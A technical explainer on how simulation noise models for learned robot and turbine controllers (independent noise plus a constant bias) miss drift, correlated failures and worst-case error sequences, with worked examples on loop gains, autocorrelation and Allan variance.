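# Sensor errors in learned control: when independent noise and constant bias in simulation miss correlated, worst-case failures

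## Learned controllers, their sensors and the usual noise model

A learned controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands for a machine, such as joint torques for a walking robot or a new heading for a wind turbine. Engineers usually train the network by trial and error in a simulator, then move it to the real machine. Simulated sensors are much more accurate than real ones, so engineers add errors to the simulated readings, most often a little fresh random noise at every time step and an offset that stays constant for the whole simulated run. Real sensors also have errors that this noise model leaves out. They drift over minutes or hours, several can fail together from one cause such as ice, and some errors grow or shrink depending on what the machine is doing.

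### The feedback loop

A controller and its machine form a loop. The sensors produce a reading, the controller computes a command from it, the command moves the machine, and the next reading reflects the machine's new position. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026), a survey of how simulators differ from real robots, represents one run of this loop as a sequence s₀, z₀, a₀, s₁, z₁, a₁ and so on. The state s is the true configuration of the robot and its surroundings, z is the observation the sensors return, and a is the action. On a real machine, the controller has z, and perhaps a memory of earlier observations and actions, but not s.

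A sensor error can do more damage in a controller than in a program that labels photographs. A corrupted photograph yields only one wrong label, but a corrupted reading yields a wrong command, which changes the machine's true state and so affects every later reading. Suppose a drone should hover at 10 m and its altimeter reads 0.3 m too high. At 10 m, the controller receives a reading of 10.3 m and commands a descent until the altimeter reads the desired 10.0 m, which leaves the drone at a true height of 9.7 m.

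### Training in simulation

In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, a score that the simulator computes at every step, and an algorithm searches for the rule linking readings to commands that earns the highest total. The usual beginner's exercise is to balance a pole upright on a moving cart. In Isaac Lab's *Creating a Direct Workflow RL Environment*, a tutorial for NVIDIA's robot simulator, the network for this task receives four numbers and returns one, the push on the cart. The reward adds 1 point for every step without failure, subtracts 2 when the run ends in failure, and subtracts smaller amounts for tilt and speed. A run, or episode, ends when the cart or pole strays too far or time runs out, and the simulator then resets the scene. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make commands that led to high scores more likely.

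The method needs a great deal of experience. OpenAI taught a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block using 384 worker machines that generated about two years of simulated experience per hour (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*). Simulation has since moved to graphics processors. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes thousands of copies of a scene running side by side, and reports that the simulator's predecessor cut training times from days to hours. Physical robots could not supply this much experience. OpenAI's hand broke often enough during the final tests alone that the team counted breakage among its main difficulties.

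A simulator stores the exact position of every part, and the simplest simulated sensor outputs that value unchanged. On NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Isaac Simulator IMU Sensor noise parameter*, phr0201 asked for the noise figures of the simulated inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The user was told that the sensor had no noise at the time because it read the exact physics values, and that users could add random noise themselves. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators often omit inertial sensor drift, the reflections that cause errors in satellite positioning, and delays.

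Some sensors are so hard to simulate that researchers leave them out. The fingertips of OpenAI's robot hand contained pressure sensors, each a small balloon of fluid. The fluid's pressure varied with the force of contact, but also with the weather, the temperature and the shape of whatever the finger touched. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not give those readings to the controller because they saw no good way to simulate the errors.

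Domain randomization is the standard remedy for the wider mismatch between simulator and world. The designer trains the network on many simulations with different physical properties, hoping that the real machine will fall within their range. OpenAI's team varied the masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times their nominal values, surface friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times, and joint damping between 0.3 and 3 times, drawing new values for each episode. (The randomization example in Isaac Lab's tutorial still has the same ranges for friction and damping.) On the real robot hand, the controller trained with every randomization achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with 0 for the one trained without any. Training with every randomization took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3, or 50 hours of real time instead of 1.5.

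### Truth plus noise plus bias

Sensor error enters this scheme as one more thing to randomize, and the usual formula fits on a line:

reading(t) = truth(t) + η(t) + β

The term η(t) is independent noise, which the simulator draws afresh at every time step from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The term β is the episodic bias, which the simulator draws once at the start of the episode and adds unchanged at every step. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) call the combination "procedural noise" and draw β from a uniform distribution between −β_max and +β_max.

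Other projects draw both terms from normal distributions. OpenAI's hand project did so in 2018, as did *DeXtreme* (2022), which is also about a robot hand turning a cube and gives the formula as f(x) = x + δ + ε. In *DeXtreme*, an automatic procedure sets the widths of the two distributions and leaves some of the simulated scenes without noise.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose σ is 0.10 m for the drone above and the simulator draws β = +0.30 m at the start of the episode. At each step, the controller commands a move equal to half the difference between 10 m and the reading.

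| Step | True height (m) | η (m) | β (m) | Reading (m) | Commanded move (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | +0.08 | +0.30 | 10.38 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 9.81 | −0.11 | +0.30 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 9.81 | +0.05 | +0.30 | 10.16 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 9.73 | −0.07 | +0.30 | 9.96 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 9.75 | +0.09 | +0.30 | 10.14 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 9.68 | −0.04 | +0.30 | 9.94 | +0.03 |

After six steps the drone is at 9.71 m, and it will hover around 9.70 m from then on. If e is the drone's height relative to 9.70 m, each step halves e and subtracts half of the newest noise η, so e(t+1) = ½e(t) − ½η(t). In the long run, the height varies with a standard deviation of σ/√3, about 6 cm. A gentler controller that corrects only a tenth of the gap at each step would reduce this to about 2 cm. With either controller, the bias β still shifts the true height by its full 30 cm.

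At the next reset the simulator draws another β, perhaps −0.12 m, and over thousands of episodes training covers the whole range of offsets. Whether the network can learn to correct them depends on what else it can measure. With only the altimeter it can't, because a drone at 9.7 m whose altimeter reads 0.3 m high gets the same readings as a drone at 10 m with no bias. With a second source of information and some memory, a network can work out the offset in the first few steps and correct for it afterwards. Andrychowicz and colleagues found something similar for physical properties. After the network had handled a block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

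*DeXtreme*, the OpenAI paper and the Isaac Lab documentation all call β "correlated noise". The term is defensible, since β is constant within an episode and so perfectly correlated from one step to the next. But "episodic bias" is safer, because a reader could easily take "correlated noise" to mean that the simulation included drift, which it did not.

### The recipe in Isaac Lab

Isaac Lab users can set up this noise model in a few lines of configuration. *Source code for isaaclab.utils.noise.noise_cfg* defines constant, uniform and Gaussian noise, and lets the user add the noise to a signal, multiply the signal by it, or replace the signal with it. The built-in NoiseModelWithAdditiveBias implements the formula above, combining noise at every step with a bias sampled at every reset.

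The balancing tutorial's example gives sensor readings per-step noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bias with a standard deviation of 0.0001. For commands, the values are 0.05 and 0.015. These numbers are presumably there to illustrate the syntax, but they make the typical bias in the readings a twentieth of the typical per-step noise. Anyone who copied them into a real project would train a controller with almost no exposure to sensor offsets, while believing that the training had covered bias.

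Until mid-2025, Isaac Lab's noise model drew a single bias at reset and added it to every signal. In the balancing task, the cart's position, the pole's angle and both speeds therefore received the same numerical offset, despite their different units. On a robot with twelve joint sensors, all twelve angles shifted together, so the differences between joints stayed free of bias. The possible offsets of twelve sensors form a twelve-dimensional space, and by default the model sampled only one line through it. Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog* records the correction under version 0.42.10, dated 25 June 2025. A new setting, sample_bias_per_component, gives each signal an independent bias by default, and users can switch it off to restore the shared bias. Isaac Lab's *Release Notes* list the change under version 2.1.1.

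The shared bias was a poor model of common-cause error, where one physical cause affects several sensors, because it shifted every signal by the same amount regardless of what the signal measured. The date still matters when judging older work, because a controller hardened with the earlier default was trained on a much narrower set of offsets than the formula suggests.

Isaac Lab's basic noise class does not model drift. A comment in *Source code for omni.isaac.lab.utils.noise.noise_model* (2024) mentions a random walk, an error that takes a small random step from its previous value each time, as something a user might build on top of the class. Gazebo, another widely used robot simulator, does have a setting for drift. Its *sdf::SDF_VERSION_NAMESPACE::Noise Class Reference* lists a slowly varying bias with its own standard deviation and correlation time, and gives about 3,600 seconds as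 a typical correlation time. With that value, a constant approximates the bias well in short runs. If the correlation decays exponentially, the bias moves by only about a tenth of its usual size in a twenty-second episode. The approximation no longer holds over an hour of operation.

### What the recipe gets right

The usual noise model is popular partly because it takes little computation: one random draw and one or two additions per signal and step, which is negligible even across thousands of simulated robots. It also has only two numbers to tune per sensor, and engineers often have a decent idea of at least one of them. The model needs an estimate of a sensor's momentary uncertainty, but not of how its errors are correlated over time. Quick and colleagues remark that most sensors come with the first estimate, while the correlation is rarely clear.

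The usual noise model also helps, at least sometimes. OpenAI's team trained one controller without noise on its readings, kept every other randomization, and compared it with the fully randomized controller on the real hand, with ten trials each. When motion capture tracked the block, the median was 13 rotations for the fully randomized controller and 8.5 for the one trained without noise. Individual trials ranged from 1 to 50, so the difference could easily be luck, and the team calls it unclear. Motion capture is also accurate to about 0.02 mm, so the controllers had little sensor error to cope with. When cameras estimated the block's position instead, with an average error of about 9 mm, the medians were 11.5 and 3.5. That is better evidence, though ten trials are still few, and the effects of η and β can't be separated because both were removed together. The camera errors were larger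 than the noise in training, and the fully randomized controller still coped with them, which counts in the recipe's favour.

*Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023) separates fresh noise from offsets that last the whole episode. It studies a robot that pushes an object to a target without gripping it, and reports tests of one controller over 1,000 episodes at various noise levels. Some of the errors had standard deviations comparable to the tolerance for success, which was 0.75 cm in position and about 10° in angle. The controller held up well against both kinds of error. The offsets hurt it more than fresh noise did, which is consistent with the drone calculation, and a little fresh noise even seemed to improve its results.

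Training with independent noise and constant bias produces controllers that tolerate jitter and fixed offsets, and skipping it would be a mistake. But passing a test under this noise model is limited evidence of how a controller will handle other errors. The pushing tests included only these two kinds of error. OpenAI's cameras made real errors, but in a laboratory with a white background and a block that was wiped clean between trials. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that controllers trained on simple Gaussian noise may fail when real errors persist over time and depend on the machine's state. They describe this as a known symptom but give no experiment showing how severe it is.

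To decide what to add to η and β, someone who builds or judges a learned controller needs to know how large real sensor errors can plausibly get and how fast they can change, which of them would do the most harm, and whether a controller trained against those errors in simulation also withstands them on a real machine.

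## Why independent noise and a constant bias miss the dangerous errors

Independent noise averages out and a constant bias doesn't change, so a controller trained with them can score well in simulation by averaging recent readings, subtracting an offset it estimated earlier, or checking its sensors against each other. These strategies can fail on real sensors, whose errors often don't average out or stay constant. Random draws also almost never produce the error sequences that would do the most harm.

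### Averaging recent readings

Some controllers have memory and can average their readings over time. A recurrent network carries numbers forward from one step to the next, while other networks receive the last few readings along with the newest. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in the mean of n readings has standard deviation σ/√n. For a sensor that reports 50 times a second, averaging over one second reduces this to about 0.14σ, as long as the true value hardly changes in that second.

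Drift does not average out so easily. A common model for it is the first-order Gauss–Markov error, in which each error keeps a fraction φ of the previous one and adds a small random kick:

b(t+1) = φ b(t) + √(1 − φ²) σ ε(t), with φ = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here ε is drawn independently for each reading from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, Δt is the time between readings, and τ is the time constant, which sets how long errors stay correlated. The factor √(1 − φ²) keeps the long-run standard deviation at σ for any φ. Two errors a time s apart have a correlation of exp(−s/τ). When τ is close to zero, the errors are effectively independent, and when τ is very long, the error is effectively a constant bias. The usual noise model covers only these two extremes.

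Suppose τ is 10 seconds and the sensor again reports 50 times a second, so that φ = 0.998. The variance of the mean of n readings is

(σ²/n²) [n + 2 Σ (n − k) φᵏ], summing k from 1 to n − 1.

For n = 50, the variance is 0.968σ², which gives a standard deviation of 0.98σ. Averaging for one second therefore removes 2% of the drifting error, compared with 86% of independent noise. The controller would have to average for about sixteen and a half minutes to reduce the drifting error to 0.14σ.

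In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network in simulation to join two parts held in the same robot hand, such as a marker and its cap. During training, the network received each part's position with fresh noise at every step (standard deviation 1 cm per axis) and no episodic bias. The researchers then tested the trained network with larger fresh noise and, separately, with the original noise plus a constant offset.

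On the marker task, the network scored about 1,280 in the main comparison. Fresh noise of 3 cm lowered the score to 964, and a constant offset of 3 cm lowered it to 671, about twice the drop for an error of nominally the same size. On a syringe task, large offsets pushed the score below that of a network with no camera information. Pei and colleagues mention misaligned coordinate frames and poor camera calibration as realistic causes of such offsets. They suspect that the network's memory of its joint angles explains its tolerance of noise. They did not try training with an episodic bias, which would probably have closed some of the gap.

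They also measured an error that neither test reproduces. With the parts held still, they covered more and more of each one and recorded how far the camera's position estimate moved. Most estimates stayed within 1.5 cm, but covering much of a part produced large errors or made the software lose track of it. During a real assembly the fingers cover the parts, so this error depends on the controller's commands. The physical hand still completed between 15 and 17 of 20 assemblies on each task, which suggests that the camera errors in that laboratory were mostly within what the network could tolerate.

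### Subtracting an old offset

When a sensor's bias is constant within each training episode, an estimate of it that is right in the first second stays right until the episode ends, so training does not discourage the network from keeping that estimate indefinitely.

An estimate of a sensor's error becomes less accurate as the error drifts. Suppose a controller determines a Gauss–Markov error, with standard deviation σ and time constant τ, exactly at the start and keeps subtracting that value. After a time s, the remaining error has variance 2σ²(1 − exp(−s/τ)). This exceeds σ² once s passes τ ln 2, which is 6.9 seconds for a time constant of 10 seconds. From then on, the mean-square error is larger with the correction than without it. After 20 seconds, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 1.3σ.

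A controller that faces drift has to keep revising its estimate. Leon and Kara (2026), in *Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Beyond i.i.d. Noise*, prove a related result for random disturbances to a machine's motion rather than its sensors. When the disturbances are independent, the best controller needs only the machine's current state. When each disturbance depends on earlier ones, the controller also needs a probability distribution over past disturbances, which it updates at every step. If the influence of the past fades exponentially, a limited window of recent states and commands works nearly as well as this distribution. Under independent noise the distribution never changes, so training does not reward a network for learning to update it.

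A recurrent network can use its memory to track drift, but training does not guarantee that it will learn to do so. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyses a small linear system in which a hidden, persistent disturbance affects the only quantity the controller can measure. The best controller without memory is only 10.4% worse than the ideal one, but a standard learning algorithm converges, on average, to a controller 35% worse than that. The algorithm attributes the persistence of the disturbance to the measured quantity, so it overestimates how much a deviation matters and corrects far too strongly. In experiments with neural networks, adding memory did not help, but changing how far ahead the algorithm looked before relying on its own estimates did. The disturbance acted on the machine and not on its sensor, and Gözel does not claim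 that memory is useless in general.

### Checking sensors against each other

Extra sensors help in the same way as extra readings, and the help depends on the same assumption. If n sensors have errors of standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Four altimeters with independent errors of 0.30 m give an average that is good to 0.15 m. If ice or a pressure change gives their errors a correlation of 0.8, the average is good only to 0.28 m, which is barely better than a single altimeter. Comparing the readings doesn't reveal the problem either, because a common-cause error that shifts all four by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged.

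A network is more likely to learn this kind of cross-checking when the simulator draws each sensor's error separately, as Isaac Lab now does by default. In such training, one sensor's error rarely appears consistent with the readings from all the others.

Turan and Jäschke (2024) give some evidence of this in *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems*, using a simulated distillation column, a tall vessel that separates two liquids by their boiling points. One network received all 30 measurements and another received only four temperatures. A third learned which nine measurements to use, and did worse than both even under ordinary noise. In each simulated training run, every sensor had its own error, drawn separately at the start and then held constant. Turan and Jäschke point out that the networks could not estimate these offsets because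 they had no memory. But in the network with 30 inputs, the offsets could still cancel out.

The two networks did about equally well under the errors they had trained on, with average costs of 0.0096 for 30 measurements and 0.0094 for four. Turan and Jäschke then drew errors only from the extremes of the allowed range. Temperature errors were now 0.775 kelvin in either direction, compared with a usual standard deviation of 0.23. The network with 30 measurements gave the most erratic commands and controlled the temperatures worst. They suggest that it had learned to cancel errors by combining measurements, and that this failed once the errors no longer followed the expected distribution.

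That is plausible, but the test can't show whether it is true. The new errors were much larger as well as differently distributed, and the evidence is a set of plotted runs without a score for each network. The network with 30 inputs also measured the liquid entering the column and reacted sharply to changes in it, so errors in that measurement could also affect its control. The result is still a useful warning because two controllers that seemed equal under the training noise performed differently under errors that stayed within the permitted range.

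### Random draws seldom form a harmful pattern

An error sequence does the most damage when its ups and downs match the machine's movements. Independent noise does this only by chance. If the harmful pattern lasts 20 steps and each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that one sensor's noise matches all 20 signs is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. For two sensors at once, it is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. A bias that stays constant through an episode can't produce such a pattern, because it never changes sign.

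Modern simulators run for billions of steps, so a given 20-step error pattern on a single sensor will occasionally occur during training. But the errors will be of ordinary size, and the pattern will usually end after those 20 steps. One such event among a million ordinary ones also has little effect on the average score that training maximizes.

Tests with Gaussian noise have the same blind spot, yet they are still a common way to show that a controller is robust. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a controller that reads the lift force on a cylinder and adjusts the flow around it. Noise with a standard deviation of 59% of the signal's natural scale reduced the controller's benefit by only about 5%. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a learned controller for an electric vehicle kept its path error at about 0.31 m at all noise levels up to the one used in training,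 and got sharply worse only at more than two and a half times that level. Both results are good evidence that the controllers tolerate jitter. How much they imply about other errors depends on the control loop, and for linear loops it can be calculated exactly.

### Three gains of a linear loop

A loop is linear if doubling an error doubles its effect and the effects of separate errors add up. Suppose a sensor has an error of size 1 for a single step and is accurate otherwise. Let h₀ be the resulting deviation of the machine at that step, h₁ the deviation one step later, and so on. This list of numbers is the loop's impulse response. For any sequence of errors w, the deviation at time T is then

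z(T) = h₀ w(T) + h₁ w(T−1) + h₂ w(T−2) + …

Three kinds of error lead to three different gains.

- A constant bias β comes out of the sum as a common factor, so the deviation settles at |β| times |Σh|. Positive and negative values of h cancel.
- With independent noise the variances add, so the deviation has standard deviation σ√(Σh²). Mathematicians write the square root as ‖h‖₂.
- The worst error with a size of at most 1 has the same sign as h at every step, looking backwards from time T. Every term is then positive, and the deviation reaches Σ|h|, written ‖h‖₁.

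Boyd and Barratt's 1991 textbook on linear control derives the last two gains, including the argument about matching signs, in the chapters that begin with *Norms of Signals*. It also covers errors whose size and rate of change are both limited. There is no simple formula for the worst of these errors, but a computer can find it reliably because every local optimum in the search is also a global one.

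Control theorists were designing against the worst bounded disturbance long before learned controllers were common. In *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances* (1986), Vidyasagar assumed a disturbance that starts as a signal of limited size but is otherwise arbitrary, and looked for the controller that minimizes the machine's largest deviation. H∞ control, the rival theory of the time, limited the disturbance's total energy, which is a poor fit for an error that never stops. Dahleh and Pearson extended Vidyasagar's approach to systems with several inputs and outputs in *L1-Optimal Feedback Controllers for MIMO Discrete-Time Systems* (1987). The field became known as ℓ₁-optimal control, after the norm ‖h‖₁. *System Level Synthesis* (2019) turns the design problem into a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly.

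### A loop that rings

The gap between these gains can be very large. Take an invented loop with

hₖ = 0.98ᵏ cos(πk/10).

After a single bad reading, the machine swings once every 20 steps, and the swing shrinks by 2% each step. At 50 steps a second, that is 2.5 swings a second, and the swing halves in about 34 steps. We assume the sensor error stays within ±1 and give the random errors a standard deviation of 1/3, which puts the limit at three standard deviations. The formulas then give these results.

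| Sensor error | Effect on the machine |
|---|---|
| Constant bias of 1 | 0.71 |
| Independent noise, σ = 1/3 | standard deviation 1.20 |
| Gauss–Markov error, σ = 1/3, τ = 10 s | standard deviation 0.34 |
| Gauss–Markov error, σ = 1/3, τ = 3 steps | standard deviation 2.1 |
| Triangle wave, changing by 0.1 per step | 10.4 |
| Worst sequence within ±1 | 31.8 |

The constant bias looks harmless because each half-swing nearly cancels the one before. The worst sequence of errors alternates between about ten steps at +1 and ten at −1, in time with the swing. Its effect is 45 times that of the constant bias and more than 26 times the standard deviation of the effect of independent noise. In a million steps, a simulation with independent noise would typically show a largest deviation of around 6. To get 90% of the way to the worst case, the signs of the noise have to match those of the worst sequence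 for about 115 steps. The error at every tenth step has no effect, so roughly a hundred signs have to match, which has a probability near 10⁻³⁰.

Slow drift disturbs this loop less than independent noise of the same size, so replacing the independent noise in a simulator with a ten-second drift would make the test easier. The most harmful Gauss–Markov error has a time constant of about three steps, which puts much of its variation near the frequency of the swing, but even this error produces a standard deviation of only 2.1. More realistic random errors are worth simulating, but sampling them is still a poor way to find the worst case.

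If the sensor's error can change by at most 0.1 per step, it can't jump from +1 to −1. In the ten steps of a half-swing, a triangle wave can move only from +0.5 to −0.5, and its effect is 10.4, about a third of the worst sequence's. Adding a constant 0.5, so that the wave runs between 0 and 1, raises the effect to 10.7, the largest possible within the size and rate limits. So this one assumption about how fast the error can change reduces the estimated worst-case effect on this loop by about a factor of three.

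These figures also show why an experiment has to vary correlation and size separately. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers on six standard simulated tasks with three learning algorithms, adding time-correlated noise to every reading. Reward fell significantly in 13 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm. The noise followed z(t) = αz(t−1) + ε(t), with ε at a standard deviation of 1 for every signal, whatever its units. This formula omits the Gauss–Markov factor that keeps the overall size constant, so the errors are 2.3 times as large at α = 0.9 as at α = 0. Mysore also describes α = 0 as the clean baseline. The experiment shows that large, correlated errors during training do harm, but not how much of the harm comes from the correlation.

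### Neural controllers are not linear

For a learned controller, ‖h‖₁ is only a guide, because the network's response to a large error is not simply a scaled-up response to a small one, and motors reach their limits. The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. A walking robot with both feet on the ground may tolerate a false tilt reading that would make it fall in mid-stride, and after a fall there are no later corrections to add up.

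Engineers can still define a gain for such a system, but it depends on more than the loop itself. *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization* (2009) defines it for a chosen undisturbed motion, a fixed stretch of time and a limit on the size of the disturbance. The gain is the largest departure from that motion that any permitted disturbance can cause, divided by the size limit. The size limit doesn't affect the gain of a linear loop, but the gain of a nonlinear loop can be small for errors up to some size and then rise steeply.

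An engineer can measure h for a learned controller by giving it one small false reading in simulation and recording what follows. The result applies to small errors near the simulated motion. This test takes little computation and can reveal a loop that rings, and the signs of h give a sensible first guess at a harmful error sequence. For large errors, the effects no longer add, so matching the signs of h may not give the worst sequence. Finding a harmful one then requires trying candidate sequences in the simulator.

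### When the simple noise model is enough

In some loops, such as the hovering drone that corrects half of its measured height error at each step, a constant bias is the worst bounded error. The drone's impulse response is −½, −¼, −⅛ and so on. These terms all have the same sign, so nothing cancels when they are summed, and |Σh| and ‖h‖₁ both equal 1, while ‖h‖₂ is 0.58. If the altimeter can be wrong by at most 0.30 m, no sequence of errors can move the drone further from its target than a constant error of 0.30 m would.

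*Norms of Signals* gives a general way to check whether a constant error is the worst case, using the curve of the machine's deviation over time after a constant error of 1 is switched on. The worst-case gain equals the total of all the rises and falls in that curve. If the deviation rises to its final value without ever falling, there is only one rise, and a constant error is the worst. Well-damped loops with one important sensor often come close to this behavior. An episodic bias with a wide enough range is adequate for them, provided that testing includes the extremes of that range.

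With many sensors, random draws may miss the extreme combinations of errors even when each error is constant. If a robot has twelve joint sensors and each has a bias of random sign, the worst combination of signs comes up about once in 4,096 episodes, and even then the twelve biases are rarely all near their limits. Trying the extreme combinations directly is more reliable.

A controller that has learned to subtract offsets also fails the steady-rise test. Suppose the drone uses a second, slower source of height information to subtract a running average of the altimeter's past errors. This eventually removes any constant error, so Σh is zero and the drone will do very well in tests with an episodic bias. But if the altimeter's error stays at −0.30 m until the average has settled there and then jumps to +0.30 m, the corrected reading will be wrong by 0.60 m, twice the raw altimeter's largest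 possible error. A test of a controller with memory should therefore include errors that change after the controller has had time to adapt to them.

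## Measuring real sensor errors and setting limits on them

In the ringing loop above, a limit on how fast the sensor's error could change cut the worst-case effect by a factor of three. Such a limit is useful only if it describes the actual sensor, and data sheets rarely give one. The engineer usually has to measure the error, determine how it varies over time and what it depends on, and then decide which error sequences are plausible.

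### Recording the error

Measuring a sensor's errors starts with recording its output alongside that of a more accurate instrument. OpenAI's hand project had an excellent reference in its motion capture system, but a much less accurate one can also work. If the reference's errors are independent of the sensor's and a third as large, the difference between the two readings has a standard deviation only 5% above that of the sensor's errors.

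Timing errors are easy to mistake for sensor errors. If the two clocks disagree by 50 ms and the machine moves at 2 m/s, the difference between the two recordings contains a false error of 10 cm, which changes sign whenever the machine turns round. Shifting one recording in time until it best matches the other usually removes this error.

Plotting the error over time before computing any statistics helps reveal jumps, gaps and frozen readings that a standard deviation would hide. A trend over the day often indicates a temperature effect. The recordings should include cold starts, bad weather and the full range of speeds and loads. They should also include many separate power-ups, because some sensors start with a new offset each time, and an afternoon of data without a restart contains only one.

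### Autocorrelation

The autocorrelation of an error is its correlation with its own value k steps later:

r(k) = Σ (e_t − ē)(e_{t+k} − ē) / Σ (e_t − ē)²

Here ē is the mean error over the recording. For independent noise, r(k) is close to zero at every k above 0, and about 95% of those values fall within ±2/√N for N readings. For a Gauss–Markov error, r(k) decays as exp(−kΔt/τ), so the time constant τ is the lag kΔt at which r(k) falls to 0.37.

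Most sensors have both jitter and drift, so the curve drops from 1 to the drift's share of the variance at the first step, then decays slowly. If it drops to 0.4 at the first step and takes another 30 seconds to reach 0.15, drift makes up 40% of the variance and has a time constant of about 30 seconds. A constant offset doesn't show up in the curve because the formula subtracts the mean, so the engineer has to get it from the means of separate recordings.

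Measuring slow drift requires long recordings. For estimating a mean, a recording of length T of an error with time constant τ is equivalent to about T/(2τ) independent readings. If the time constant is one hour, a day of data is equivalent to about 12 independent readings, even if the sensor takes a thousand readings a second.

Treating correlated readings as a smaller "effective number" of independent ones doesn't work for rare events. Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, study aircraft receivers that raise an alert when position estimates from different sets of satellites disagree. For height, the allowed chance of a false alert is four in a million per 15 seconds. If the errors were independent from one second to the next, each of the 15 readings could have a fifteenth of that. When the errors have a time constant of 100 seconds, engineers commonly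 treat the 15 readings as one and give each the full four in a million. Dunik and Orejas calculated the probability with the correlation included and found that the allowance per reading should be about five times the allowance for independent errors, instead of fifteen times. Using an effective number of readings to predict how often a sensor will exceed its limit could easily lead to a similar mistake.

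### Allan variance of a gyroscope

The physicist David Allan devised another tool in the 1960s, for atomic clocks, and engineers now use it routinely on gyroscopes. They cut the recording into consecutive blocks of length T, average each block, and compare neighbors:

AVAR(T) = ½ × the mean of (ȳ_{i+1} − ȳ_i)²

The Allan deviation is the square root of the Allan variance. Computing it for block lengths from a fraction of a second to hours shows how well a sensor's average reading over one block predicts its average over the next. The calculation subtracts each block's average from the next, which cancels constant offsets. A gyroscope bolted to a table therefore needs no reference instrument, because its true rotation is the Earth's, which is constant.

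On a plot with logarithmic axes, each kind of error gives the curve a characteristic shape. Independent noise makes the curve fall as 1/√T, a random walk makes it rise as √T, and a steady trend makes it rise in proportion to T. A Gauss–Markov error produces a hump that peaks at 0.62σ when T is 1.89τ, so an engineer can calculate σ and τ from the peak.

This example uses an invented gyroscope with values one might expect from an inexpensive model. Averaged over one second, its jitter is 0.005° per second. Its drift has a standard deviation of 0.002° per second (7.2° per hour) and a time constant of 500 seconds.

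| Block length T | Allan deviation (° per hour) | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 18 | jitter |
| 10 s | 5.8 | jitter |
| 70 s | 3.0 | both equally |
| 945 s | 4.5 | drift |
| 10,000 s | 2.2 | drift |

Beyond the dip at 70 seconds, longer averaging stops helping, at least for blocks of practical length. Data sheets often quote the value at the dip as the gyroscope's "bias stability", but the actual bias can be larger. In this example, the drift's standard deviation is 2.4 times as large. The figure also leaves out the offset at power-up and any effect of temperature, since the test usually takes place at a constant temperature.

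When a robot works out its heading by adding up this gyroscope's readings, jitter contributes about 0.02° of error and drift about 0.04° over a 20-second simulated episode. After an hour, jitter has contributed 0.3° and drift 3.5°. The short episodes typical of training would make this drift look harmless, even if the simulator modeled it correctly.

### Errors that depend on the surroundings and the machine

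A satellite receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a signal. Near buildings, it also picks up reflections that have taken a longer route, which distort the measurement and cause what engineers call multipath error. Dunik and Orejas write that models of the distance error often use a time constant of about 100 seconds, although the error combines reflections, atmospheric delay and the receiver's own smoothing, which may each have a different time constant.

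The time constant of multipath error depends largely on how the receiver moves, so a value measured in a parked car is a poor estimate for a moving one. At a fixed antenna, the error changes slowly as the satellites cross the sky. With GPS, it nearly repeats every 23 hours and 56 minutes, when the satellites return to the same positions, so comparing recordings from successive days is a good way to identify it. When a car drives towards a wall, the extra path of the reflection shortens by up to two meters for every meter driven, and the error can go through its whole cycle many times a second.

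Physics sometimes limits how large a sensor error can be. The most precise GPS receivers measure the phase of the radio wave, and the main GPS signal has a wavelength of about 19 cm. A reflected wave that is weaker than the direct one shifts the phase of the combined signal by less than 90°, or a quarter of a wavelength, so the error from a single reflection is less than 4.8 cm. This limit no longer applies if a building blocks the direct signal.

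A wind turbine's vane usually sits on top of the housing behind the rotor, so it measures air that the blades have already deflected, by an amount that depends on the wind speed and on how the turbine is running. The turbine uses the vane to turn its rotor into the wind, so an uncorrected offset misaligns the rotor by the same angle. Under a common approximation, power is proportional to the cube of the cosine of this angle, so an error of 5° reduces power by about 1% and an error of 10° by about 4.5%.

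To find such a dependence, the engineer compares the vane with a better reference, such as an upwind mast or a laser instrument that measures the wind in front of the rotor, and sorts the errors by wind speed. Suppose the vane reads 2° too high at 6 m/s and 4° too low at 12 m/s. If the data contain equal amounts of both, the errors have a mean of −1° and a standard deviation of 3°, which looks like ordinary noise. But when the wind rises from 6 to 12 m/s, the error shifts by 6° over the same period, which a bias held constant within each episode can't represent, however wide its range.

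Turbines of the same model have roughly the same swing, so the errors of neighboring vanes are correlated. If the correlation disappears once the engineer subtracts the average error at each wind speed, their shared dependence on wind speed was the cause, and the remaining errors can be treated as separate. If it persists, something else is acting on several vanes at once, perhaps temperature or the way technicians aligned them. Computing the correlations separately for cold, wet and calm weather is also worthwhile, because a cause that acts only in frost may hardly affect the figure for the whole year.

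### Two frozen vanes at Perpignan

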